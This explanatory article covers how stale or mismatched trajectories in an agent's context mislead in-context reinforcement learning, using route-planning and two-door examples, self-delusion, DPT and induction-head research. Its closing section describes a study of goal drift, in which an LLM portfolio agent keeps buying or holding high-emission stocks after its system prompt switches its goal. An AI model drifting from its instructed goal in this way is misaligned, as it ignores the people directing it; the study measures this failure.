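# Stale demonstrations and retrieved trajectories: how records of an old policy mislead an agent

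## What a recorded trajectory says, and what goes out of date

A stale trajectory is a record of past behaviour that makes an agent's decisions worse because the rule of behaviour that produced it, or the task it served, is out of date. The problem affects software agents that adapt by reading worked examples, their own earlier attempts, or cases retrieved from a memory store, while their internal parameters (the "weights") stay fixed. Even a completely accurate record can lead such an agent to a worse choice, which is harder to notice than a plain error.

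The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which an agent chooses an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its estimate of the situation before choosing again. The situation is called the state. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

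Suppose a language model plans routes for a delivery company and reads last year's route logs each morning before it sends out a van. The state is the van's location and cargo, the actions are the roads it can take, and the reward is −1 for each minute of driving, so a 30-minute trip has a return of −30. The van can get from the depot to the hospital by the ring road in 30 minutes. It can also cross the bridge, which takes 10 minutes and leads to a junction where the rest of the trip takes 25 minutes by Market Street or 8 by River Lane. Last year's driver made the trip 100 times. She took the ring road 90 times and the bridge 10 times, continuing by Market Street on nine of those 10 trips and by River Lane on one.

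Each of those mornings left a trajectory, a recorded sequence of observations, actions and, if logged, rewards. The policy that produced a trajectory is its behaviour policy, and the driver is a demonstrator if the company offers her log as an example to follow. The current policy is the rule the agent now uses to choose roads. Often nobody can write the behaviour policy down. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of records without new trials, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for those records to come from one or more unknown behaviour policies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the data may also mix good and bad behaviour, and a company that pools the logs of all its drivers will have both.

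The log reaches the agent through its context, which is everything the model reads before it acts. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of such an agent as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the current observation, $C_t$ the context and $\theta$ the weights. The context has a limited size, so some person or program has to choose which trajectories, instructions and retrieved memories go into it. Improving from the actions and outcomes in $C_t$, with $\theta$ untouched, is in-context reinforcement learning. Ordinary training would instead compute new weights from the log and could then throw the log away.

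Run and Ding test for adaptation by pairing the same observation with two different contexts. An agent passes only if its action probabilities differ between the two and the context with the better current evidence brings the higher return. A route planner fails if it picks the ring road whichever log it is given, or if the log with better current evidence leads it to a worse route.

### What the log contains

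Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $d_0$ is the probability of the starting state, $H$ is the last step, and $T$, the dynamics, is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The $\pi$ factors depend on the driver, and the rest depend on the city. If two drivers work in the same city, the ratio of their probabilities for one trajectory contains only the $\pi$ factors, because $d_0$ and $T$ cancel. If one driver works in two cities, the $\pi$ factors cancel instead. A log therefore mixes evidence about roads with evidence about a person, and either can go out of date without the other.

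The recorded outcome of each action is evidence about the roads. Ten crossings of the bridge give ten measurements of it, whoever drove, and these remain accurate until the roads change. This holds only if the log records whatever affected the outcome. If the driver crossed only at six in the morning and nobody recorded the hour, the 10 minutes partly reflect her habit of crossing early.

How often each action occurs in the log is evidence about the driver. She may have taken the ring road on ninety mornings because she liked the petrol station there, not because the road was fast. An agent that assumes she knew the city can also treat her choices as evidence about the task, but its conclusions then depend on that assumption as much as on the log. Her choices also determined what the log covers. It holds one trip down River Lane, and if she had never driven there, no method could recover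 the road's travel time from her trips. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for offline reinforcement learning in general, where finding high-reward regions may be impossible if the data contain no transitions from them.

Returns combine both kinds of evidence. The standard measure is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. On the driver's ten bridge mornings the average trip took 33.3 minutes (nine trips of 35 and one of 18), against 30 for the ring road, so her returns rank the ring road first. An agent that always turns into River Lane would need only 18 minutes by the bridge. The value of the bridge is therefore −33.3 under her policy and −18 under the agent's. If the agent copies her ranking, it loses 12 minutes a trip, even though every entry in her log is accurate.

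### Four changes that look alike

The log can become less useful to the agent for several reasons. The company may have started scoring kilometres instead of minutes, which changes the reward. The city may have closed the bridge, which changes the dynamics. Another driver may have taken over in July, so the demonstrator changes halfway through the log. Or the agent may be reading its own earlier logs, and its driving may have changed since then.

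| Change | Outcomes of actions | Choice frequencies | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Places and times still true; logged scores out of date | Accurate, for a driver with the old goal | Wrong until somebody rescores the trips |
| Dynamics | False wherever the roads changed | Accurate, for a driver on the old roads | Wrong for trips through the changed part |
| Demonstrator or data collector | Still true | Differ between parts of the log | Differ too, even after the same first action |
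| The agent's own policy | Still true | Describe the agent as it used to act | Wrong for actions whose value depends on later choices |

A detailed log is very useful when the reward changes. If it includes distances, someone can rescore last year's trips in kilometres. If a bridge closes, rescoring can't bring the log up to date, and the agent needs new trips or a new map.

A change of demonstrator can look like a change in the roads. Suppose the roads stay the same, but the July driver always follows the bridge with River Lane. The average bridge trip falls from 33.3 minutes to 18, and anyone who looks only at first turns and total times will conclude that the city has widened the bridge. Times for each leg would show that Market Street still takes 25 minutes and River Lane 8, but a log of totals does not include them.

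An agent's policy can change even when its weights are fixed, because the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$ also depend on the context $C_t$. A new instruction, a new map tool or a different batch of retrieved logs changes the context, and the probabilities change with it. Agents that do update their weights have the same problem, since their past records also come from older policies. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the replay buffer, the store of experience that a learning agent keeps, as a mixture of historical behaviour policies.

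Every line of the record remains as true as it was when the demonstrator or the current policy changes, unlike a fact that has lapsed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied lapsed facts in *STALE*, using 400 expert-validated scenarios in which new evidence conflicts with something an assistant remembers about a user. The 1,200 queries, with contexts of up to 150,000 tokens, test whether the model detects that the old belief is outdated, rejects a question that presupposes it, and acts on the new state without a reminder. Models often accepted the outdated premise and struggled to see that one change in a user's situation should undo related memories. In those failures the context held a conflict that the model could have found, whereas a record of last year's driver conflicts with nothing in the context.

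### Context validity

Since a record can be true and harmful, staleness needs a definition that does not rest on truth. Run and Ding define the validity of a context item by its effect on decisions. Let $q_t(C)$ stand for the expected action value $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ of the agent's next action when it reads context $C$, in the environment as it is at time $t$. In that shorthand, the marginal value of an item $c_i$ is

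$$\nu_t(c_i) = q_t(C_t) - q_t(C_t \setminus \{c_i\}),$$

which is the expected change in action value when the agent keeps the item rather than removing it. The expectation runs over the current state, the randomness in the agent's choice of action and any randomness in retrieval. A positive value marks helpful evidence and a negative value misleading evidence. Near zero, the item makes no difference to the decision, however relevant it looks.

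The driver's log can serve as the item. Suppose that without it the agent picks the bridge and the ring road equally often, and that with it the agent copies her first turn and takes the ring road nine times in ten. After any crossing it takes River Lane. Trips then average 24 minutes without the log and 28.8 with it, so the log's value is −4.8. Now the city closes the bridge, and a van that tries it loses 20 minutes before it starts on the ring road. Trips average 40 minutes without the log and 32 with it. The value of the same log, with not a word altered, is +8. When the bridge reopens the value drops back to −4.8, and if floods close the bridge every winter the sign will flip every year. An agent that deletes the log in spring has to find out about the ring road again in December. (The log helps in winter by luck, if the driver's real reason was the petrol station. The definition is indifferent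 to that.)

So a record's age doesn't show whether it is valid. Run and Ding point out that even a recent item may come from an exploratory or corrupted behaviour policy, as it would if a trainee had spent yesterday trying streets at random. Similarity to the current situation isn't a reliable guide either. The van, the parcel and the address are the same after the bridge closes, so the closest match in the log may be a trip over the closed bridge. High return is also unreliable, because the best-scoring trip of the year was on the one morning the van took the bridge and River Lane, and that trip is the worst one to copy during the closure.

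The formula has problems as a working tool. To compute $\nu_t$, the agent would need the action values of the present environment, and with those it would have little need for the log. Removing one item at a time can also understate the combined effect of many similar items. If ten logs all favour the ring road, deleting one leaves nine, so each can have a value near zero even though the ten together add several minutes to each trip. Run and Ding's verbal definition is also wider than the formula. They call an item invalid if it uses up scarce context budget without providing useful information, but the formula removes the item without replacing it, so it does not measure the value of what else could have filled the space.

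Measurements on language model agents that use tools do show something close to a negative value. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) added stale corruption to the agents' memories in one task domain. With the corruption parameter at 0.3, a hybrid memory system showed a stale-memory harm of +0.25, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.030). A system that used a language model to extract its memories showed +0.20, which did not remain significant. An earlier version of that system, which used rigid text patterns instead of a language model, stayed at 0.05 or below because the patterns rejected corrupted records that the language model accepted. These results are pilot-scale and do not isolate the effect of a change in behaviour policy.

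In the same experiments, correct and current records sometimes had no effect. In 55 test episodes on the hard tasks, one system retrieved the correct, latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

### A separate entry for the behaviour policy

Run and Ding classify changing environments by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how clearly the agent can observe it. They list eight sources of change: reward, dynamics, observations, the meaning of actions, instructions and tool interfaces, the mix of tasks, the horizon or resource budget, and the behaviour policy. The last category includes demonstrators, data collectors, and the policies behind exploration and logging. In the failure they associate with it, demonstrated or retrieved trajectories reflect a policy mismatch rather than evidence about the current task.

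They also name each setting by its place on the axes. In "behavior-policy/abrupt/noisy", the demonstrator changes suddenly and the signs of the change are unreliable, and performance depends on judging which trajectories to trust. They treat tracking a gradual drift in the dynamics as a different capability, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

The separate entry is justified, since the table above shows that a new demonstrator leaves intact exactly what a closed bridge destroys. But it doesn't fit well with the rest of their framework. They define non-stationarity as a change over time in some component of the decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards, observations and a discount factor, but not the behaviour policy. Their measure of how far an environment has moved adds up the changes in transitions and rewards, with room for further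 terms such as observations or action semantics, so it stays at zero when the July driver takes over. The list also doesn't separate a new demonstrator from a change in the agent's own policy.

The taxonomy is a proposal, since Run and Ding survey other people's work and report no experiments of their own. They also propose stress tests that would plant stale records beside valid ones. They acknowledge that research on weak data usually does not separate the effect of changing data quality from the effect of changing tasks, so a poor result could come from either. To address this, they suggest benchmarks that vary the quality of the behaviour policy and the reward separately.

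## Why an agent reads past actions as evidence about the task

How much the agent infers about the roads from the delivery driver's 90 mornings on the ring road depends on what it assumes she knew. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how much a wrong assumption distorts that inference.

### The task belief

Let $z$ stand for the hidden task, meaning whatever the agent can't observe that decides which actions are good. The task belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible values of $z$. In a record of $t$ steps, let $a_i$ be the action at step $i$, $y_i$ its outcome, and $h_{i-1}$ everything visible before the choice, including the current state. At each step the behaviour policy $\beta$ picked the action and the environment then produced the outcome, so

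$$P(z \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(z)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(y_i \mid a_i, h_{i-1}, z)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} \beta(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, z).$$

$P(z)$ is the prior, the agent's belief about the task before reading the record. The outcome product is larger for tasks that make the recorded outcomes likely, and the action product for tasks that make the recorded choices likely. The agent rarely knows the behaviour policy $\beta$, so it has to assume one.

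To compare two tasks $z$ and $z'$, divide one belief by the other. The actions then contribute the ratio

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\beta(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, z)}{\beta(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, z')}.$$

If the behaviour policy does not depend on the task once the visible history is fixed, every factor is 1 and the choices drop out. The converse also holds. Suppose the ratio equals 1 for every record that could occur, of every length. Then it equals 1 after $i$ steps and after $i-1$ steps, and dividing one by the other leaves the factor for step $i$, which must also be 1. (On a single record the factors can cancel by luck, as when an informed demonstrator picks each of two options once.)

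A behaviour policy can satisfy this condition and still be skilful. A driver who tries both roads and settles on the faster one is responding to travel times that are in the log. The outcome product already includes those times, so adding a term for her choices would count the same evidence twice. The condition fails if she also listened to a traffic report that nobody logged.

### Two doors

Suppose one of two doors is good and pays out with probability 0.6, while the other pays out with probability 0.4. Each door is equally likely to be the good one. The record shows four choices of the left door and one payoff.

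If left is good, one payoff and three failures have probability 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.0384. If right is good, the same outcomes have probability 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.0864. The odds that left is good are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, so a reader who uses only the outcomes should try the right door.

Now suppose the reader presumes that the record came from an informed demonstrator, who knows the good door and picks it 90% of the time. Each choice of left is nine times as likely if left is good (0.9 against 0.1). Four choices multiply the odds by 9⁴ = 6,561, and the odds go from 4 to 9 against the left door to 2,916 to 1 in favour of it. If the demonstrator really was informed, this is the correct answer, and the three failures were bad luck. If the demonstrator was guessing, 4 to 9 is correct, and the reader is almost certain of a door that is probably the wrong one. (A reader who allowed for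 both kinds of demonstrator would land somewhere in between.)

The agent is slow to correct this mistake. If its own pulls count as evidence only through their outcomes, each unpaid pull of the left door multiplies the odds that left is the good door by 2/3. After 19 unpaid pulls in a row, the odds still favour left at about 1.3 to 1, and the twentieth reverses the belief. Correction usually takes longer, because a bad left door still pays 40% of the time and each payoff cancels one unpaid pull. If right is the good door, the agent needs 100 pulls on average to reverse the belief, whichever doors it tries.

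### Conditioning and intervening

In the calculation so far, the agent's own pulls count as evidence only through their outcomes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why a model that learned to predict an expert will tend to treat its own actions as evidence too. They use a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model of the expert's behaviour that doesn't have this information correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize.

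The model goes wrong when it plays the game itself. If it picks box 1 at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there before the box is opened, because in every game it learned from, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was in box 1. It would be equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

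Standard Bayesian updating on an observed event is called conditioning. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should condition on outcomes and on other people's actions, but should treat its own actions as interventions, which they write with the "do" operator from causal inference. An intervention sets the action from outside the expert's decision process, which cuts the link from the hidden task to the choice. For a single action $a$ and outcome $y$, the two updates are

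$$P(z \mid a, y) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid a, z), \qquad P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(a), y) \propto P(z)\,P(y \mid a, z).$$

Treating the action as an intervention removes the action factor from the belief update. The agent learned nothing about the boxes by choosing one at random, so its belief stays at one half until it sees what is inside.

In the two-door example, suppose an agent treats its own pulls as the demonstrator's. Each time it pulls the left door and gets no reward, it multiplies the odds that left is good by 9 for the choice of left and by 2/3 for the missing reward, a net factor of 6. The table shows these odds after further unrewarded pulls of the left door.

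| How the agent reads the choices | No further pulls | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all choices | 4 to 9 | 1 to 17 | 1 to 130 | 1 to 7,482 |
| Presumes the record is informed, ignores its own choices | 2,916 to 1 | 384 to 1 | 51 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Reads every choice as an informed demonstrator's | 2,916 to 1 | 23 million to 1 | 176 billion to 1 | 10¹⁹ to 1 |

An agent in the last row can go wrong without a misleading record. If it begins with no history, pulls left at random and gets nothing, it gives odds of 6 to 1 on the left door. If it then copies the demonstrator it has in mind, it returns to that door with probability 0.79, compared with 0.42 for an agent that treats the pull as an intervention.

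Ortega and colleagues compared conditioning and intervening on a five-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among five options ("arms") with unknown payoff rates. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%. The modeled expert picked the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. With these numbers, when a pull doesn't pay, conditioning doubles the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, while intervening cuts those odds to a third. The paper shows three 20-round runs of each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled mainly on a wrong arm, and one of those pulled the same bad arm for the last 18 rounds. All three intervening runs ended mostly on the best arm. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the changes in odds follow exactly from the probabilities above.

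### Why imitation produces the error

While a model learns from demonstrations, using past actions to predict the next one improves its predictions, because every action in the training record came from the expert. When the model acts, it applies the same rule to a history of its own actions.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned from people who had heard the weather forecast. The people slowed down when the forecast warned of ice. The car has no forecast, and it may take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

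Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, measured when an agent recovers from this. They also used five arms, and gave both the feedback and the expert an error rate. For each combination of the two rates, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether the learner still made more mistakes than the expert. Learners that ignored their own actions when forming beliefs matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative. Learners that treated their own actions as evidence matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between the two. When they failed, they repeated their first random choice indefinitely and were right in one trial out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. Both kinds of learner computed their beliefs exactly from the formulas, so a lack of training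 data can't explain the difference.

The two doors have a boundary of the same kind. Suppose right is the good door but the agent is almost certain of left, and it copies a presumed demonstrator who is right with probability $q$. It then pulls left with probability $q$ and reads each pull as evidence for the door it pulled. The outcomes push the other way, by a factor of 1.5 with probability 0.6, and in the wrong direction by the same factor with probability 0.4. The average change in the logarithm of the odds on the left door is

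$$(2q-1)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;-\; 0.2\,\ln 1.5,$$

which is zero at $q = 0.6$. Above that value the false belief feeds itself, and below it the outcomes win. The boundary falls exactly where the presumed demonstrator's choices are as informative as the payoffs. This fits another result from Swamy and colleagues, who found that a less accurate expert widens the range of feedback noise in which the conditioning learner recovers.

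They also trained neural networks to control simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert could see. Plain imitation got worse when the network could read the last five steps of its history, even though that history contained clues about the target. Networks trained on an expert's corrections to their own runs did not decline sharply.

Ortega and colleagues propose corrections of this kind as the remedy, and call the method counterfactual teaching. The agent acts, and an expert who knows the task then shows what the expert would have done at that point in the agent's history. The agent learns from the expert's answer, but its own action stays in the history, so it learns that the actions there carry no hidden knowledge. At the optimum, the method produces exactly the interventional rule.

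A fixed set of demonstrations can't supply this training signal. When the agent departs from the demonstration, the recorded next step no longer applies. Another demonstration that starts with the agent's action can't replace it, because its expert may have been working on a different task. Ortega and colleagues stress that this difficulty remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. Vuorio and colleagues prove that fixed data can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden task must stay the same throughout each trajectory, and there must be infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long and visiting every state and action infinitely often. One can then estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy separately for each trajectory, and use the dynamics alone to judge which trajectories resemble the present task. Real logs fall well short of these conditions, so in practice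 Vuorio and colleagues collect extra exploration data with the imitator's own policy and learn to infer the task from that.

The remedy also requires knowing who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for an observed action and the same action taken as an intervention. Each yes-or-no event then has four possible symbols instead of two, so three events have 64 possible histories instead of eight. If a context mixes a demonstrator's steps with the agent's own without labeling them, the agent has no direct way to choose the right update for each step.

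### When the problem vanishes

If the agent can see the task, it is already certain what the task is, so no action can change its belief, and conditioning and intervening give the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often come close to this, because they identify the task without stating it. Suppose one door gives a reward 99% of the time and the other 1%. A pull without a reward divides the odds that the chosen door is the good one by 99, while misreading the choice as evidence multiplies them by only 9. The agent therefore abandons the bad door after a failure or two, whether or not it misreads its choices.

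The problem also vanishes if the behaviour policy had no hidden knowledge and the agent assumes so, since the action product is then constant. Vuorio and colleagues expect large delusions where the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, and also where the hidden variable always affects the expert but affects the environment only in places. For example, a forecast of ice may slow a driver for a whole journey when only one bridge is frozen. An agent imitating that driver has only its own speed as apparent evidence of ice until it reaches the bridge.

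Between these extremes, how much a choice counts as evidence depends on how competent the agent presumes the demonstrator to be. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption explicit with a temperature $\alpha$. Each expert action has a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's value. At a low temperature the expert nearly always picks the best action, and as the temperature rises the choices become close to random. In the two-door example, a temperature of about 0.09 gives the 90% demonstrator. Someone has to choose the temperature, and the demonstrations alone may not determine it.

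Their paper also describes a problem with informed demonstrators that correct inference doesn't remove. In its version of a classic problem, one door hides gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100), and an agent can listen first for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so its demonstrations are flawless but omit the one action that an agent without its knowledge needs. An agent that imitates them opens a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting, while an agent that listens once (and hears reliably) gets 9.

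### What the Decision-Pretrained Transformer guarantees

A model can learn the interventional update from examples if its training contexts contain no informed choices. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), to name the best action in a state given a dataset of interactions with the same task. The best action is the training label and isn't part of the dataset. They prove that, under certain assumptions, DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling, a method that draws one task at random from the task belief and then acts optimally for it.

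The proof needs the following:

- **Exact fit.** The model's action probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities of the training distribution for every state and dataset.
- **Enough coverage.** The training distribution gives those conditional probabilities a definite value, so the relevant datasets must be possible in training.
- **Compliance.** Each action in a training dataset is independent of the task, given the current state and the dataset so far. This is the condition under which the action product cancels.
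- **A matching prior.** The posterior sampler starts from the distribution of tasks used in training.

Tasks with several steps need one more change, because posterior sampling commits to a single sampled task for a whole episode. Lee and colleagues therefore also let the model read the current episode's states and actions, and train it on examples in which those actions are optimal. Within an episode, the model then treats its own actions as an expert's, which keeps it acting on the task it has in effect sampled. This is the self-delusion mechanism, which is useful here because it lasts for only one episode. After the episode, the same steps join the dataset, and the model uses only their outcomes as evidence about the task.

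Lee and colleagues also prove that two compliant data collectors give the same trained model if they can produce the same datasets, even if one chooses actions at random and the other runs a learning algorithm. This holds because neither collector uses information about the task that its dataset doesn't contain.

Compliance fails when the data collector knows something about the task that the dataset doesn't show. Lee and colleagues trained a second model, DPT-Exp, on datasets that contained extra choices of the best arm. On new datasets that mixed expert and random choices, DPT-Exp behaved like a cautious rule that favours well-tried arms, while the original DPT continued to resemble posterior sampling. Bayes' rule predicts this, because arms chosen often in DPT-Exp's training data were more likely to be good.

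The two-door record shows what happens when the collector in use differs from the one in training. The table gives the probability that the left door is good, assuming that training is perfect and that an informed demonstrator picks the good door 90% of the time.

| Collector in training | Collector of the record | Model's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Uninformed | 0.31 | 0.31 |
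| Uninformed | Informed | 0.31 | 0.9997 |
| Informed | Informed | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| Informed | Uninformed | 0.9997 | 0.31 |

Ignoring choices isn't always safe. In the second row, the model walks away from a door that an expert has picked four times. The theorem still holds there because the model matches a posterior sampler, but that sampler also ignores the expert's knowledge.

The assumption of exact fit is the other weak point when the collector changes. Lee and colleagues justify it by showing that the average error over datasets from the training collector shrinks to zero as training data grow. A dataset that this collector almost never produces has almost no weight in that average, so the model can be badly wrong on it. Their performance bound for new tasks allows the mix of tasks to change, loosening in proportion to the largest increase in any task's frequency, but it has no corresponding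 term for a new collector.

### Where the learned algorithm depends on the collector

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, study a wider family of training methods. A "context algorithm" collects each trajectory, and an "expert algorithm" supplies the action that the model should learn to predict at each step. They prove that the trained model approaches the expert's average recommendation given the part of the trajectory visible so far,

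$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(\cdot \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E^t(\cdot \mid D_T, M)\,\big|\,D_{t-1}, s_t\big],$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is the visible part, $D_T$ the complete trajectory and $M$ the environment. The average covers the possible environments and the possible continuations of the trajectory, and the context algorithm produces those continuations.

In DPT, the expert looks only at the environment and the current state, so neither the continuation nor the algorithm that generated the context matters. The context algorithm's effect also cancels in Algorithm Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a learning algorithm, if the imitated algorithm is held fixed. Usually, though, the imitated algorithm also collected the data. Lin and colleagues point out that if it performs poorly, the model will too, however many trajectories it sees.

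This dependence on the collector appears in what Lin and colleagues call approximate DPT, where nobody knows the best action and the expert labeller estimates it from the complete trajectory. Suppose the labeller names whichever door paid out more often in the whole record. After one unpaid pull of the left door, one collector stays with left for every remaining pull and another switches to right. The labeller will nearly always name left for the first collector and right for the second, so models trained on the two sets of labels learn opposite responses to the same visible history. The dependence disappears if the labeller samples its answer from the correct belief about the best action given the full trajectory, because averaging that belief over possible continuations gives the correct belief at the current step. Lin and colleagues bound the damage by how far the labeller is from this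 ideal.

Even where the target doesn't depend on the collector, the amount of data needed to learn it does. With rewards between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues bound the gap in total reward between the trained model and its target by

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training trajectories, $T$ their length, $\mathcal{N}$ a measure of the size of the model class, $\varepsilon$ the error of the best model in that class, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails and $c$ a constant. $\mathcal{R}$ measures the mismatch between the target and the collector. It is the ratio of the target's action probabilities to the collector's, multiplied over all $T$ steps and averaged over trajectories from the target. It equals 1 if the two are identical and can grow exponentially with $T$ otherwise. If the target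 picks each door half the time and the collector picks left 90% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 60 after four pulls and about 750 million after 20. $n$ would have to grow in proportion to $\mathcal{R}$ to keep the sampling part of the bound constant. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a trained model may do much better.

The bound applies to a model that starts with an empty history and fills it by acting, in environments drawn from the same distribution as in training. $\mathcal{R}$ compares the target with the training collector, and the bound has no term for a third policy whose records someone later places in the context. The framework also defines a context algorithm as a rule whose only inputs are the trajectory so far and the current state. This definition excludes the informed demonstrator at the two doors and any driver who knew something about the roads that isn't in her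 log.

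## How language model agents continue the behaviour they find in their history

Once an agent can see its task, past choices are no longer evidence about what the task is. Suppose the delivery company adds an instruction for the route planner to take the bridge and River Lane from today. An agent that used its log only to work out the task would switch routes at once, even if the log recorded 90 mornings on the ring road. A language model may still take the ring road. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token (a piece of text) from the text before it. In ordinary documents, a pattern that has held for 90 lines usually holds for the next one, so a model that continues patterns predicts well.

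A toy model shows how far this can go without any mistake about the task. Suppose the instructions carry as much weight as $k$ past steps, and the agent chooses between old and new behaviour in proportion to the weight behind each. If $c$ of the $n$ steps in its history follow the old pattern, the next step does so with probability

$$p = \frac{c}{n+k}.$$

With $k = 10$, an agent that gets a new goal after 16 steps under the old one has a 0.62 chance of continuing the old behaviour. After 32 steps, the chance is 0.76. Acting for longer under the new goal doesn't lower this chance on average, because the agent's new steps join the history. One more step raises the expected number of old-pattern steps from $c$ to $c + p$, and $(c+p)/(n+1+k)$ is again equal to $p$. An agent that purely infers its task corresponds to an infinite $k$. This agent has no false belief about the task, which self-delusion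 requires.

### What is known about the mechanism

Some parts of language models copy in roughly this way. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes "induction heads", which find earlier occurrences of the current token, attend to what followed them, and make the model more likely to predict the same thing again. The paper argues that these heads play a major role in learning from context generally, beyond literal copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supports this with experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Disabling 1% of the induction heads lowered performance on word-sequence tasks with ten examples by up to 18.3%, while disabling random heads did much less harm.

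Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dispute that reading. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task illustrated by a set of examples. Adding this encoding to a model's computation lets the model do the task with no examples in the prompt. The study covered 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In those above 1 billion, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function vector heads hurt it far more.

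These models therefore contain heads that copy and heads that encode a task, and either kind could make an agent repeat itself. An agent might copy its last purchase, or it might encode "buy the fastest-growing stock" from its history and follow that over its instructions. The experiments used short prompts without an agent or a conflicting goal, so they don't show which happens in an agent. Copying may also depend on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in small open models, the feed-forward block in the same layer as the top induction head mattered at least as much for copying as the head did.

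Evidence from agents themselves is less direct. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that each token of an agent's new reply attends disproportionately to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, attention to earlier replies rose while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. This is consistent with the agent imitating its earlier replies, but attention patterns alone can't show that imitation caused its choices.

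*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a causal test by holding the length of the history fixed and varying its content. The models kept a running total, looking up each new number in a dictionary supplied in the prompt. The researchers planted wrong totals in the model's earlier replies and scored only whether the model updated the latest total correctly. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse as the errors increased. The dictionary and the latest total contained everything the model needed, so it had no reason to use the older errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that the models were producing the most likely continuation of an error-filled text.

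### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose instructions require it to stop what it has been doing. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, in quarterly time steps. High-emission stocks grow much faster than low-emission ones, so the agent can't both maximise profit and minimise emissions. Goal drift is a departure from the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal.

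The goal-switching test creates that situation. The system prompt named low emissions as the final goal but told the agent to maximise profit until the firm managed $5 billion. The researchers chose in advance the step at which this would happen, between 2 and 64 steps into the run. The agent then had to notice that the firm had reached the threshold, buy low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. Arike and colleagues scored the next 10 steps for "drift through actions", such as buying the wrong stocks, and "drift through inaction", which meant keeping stocks the agent should have sold.

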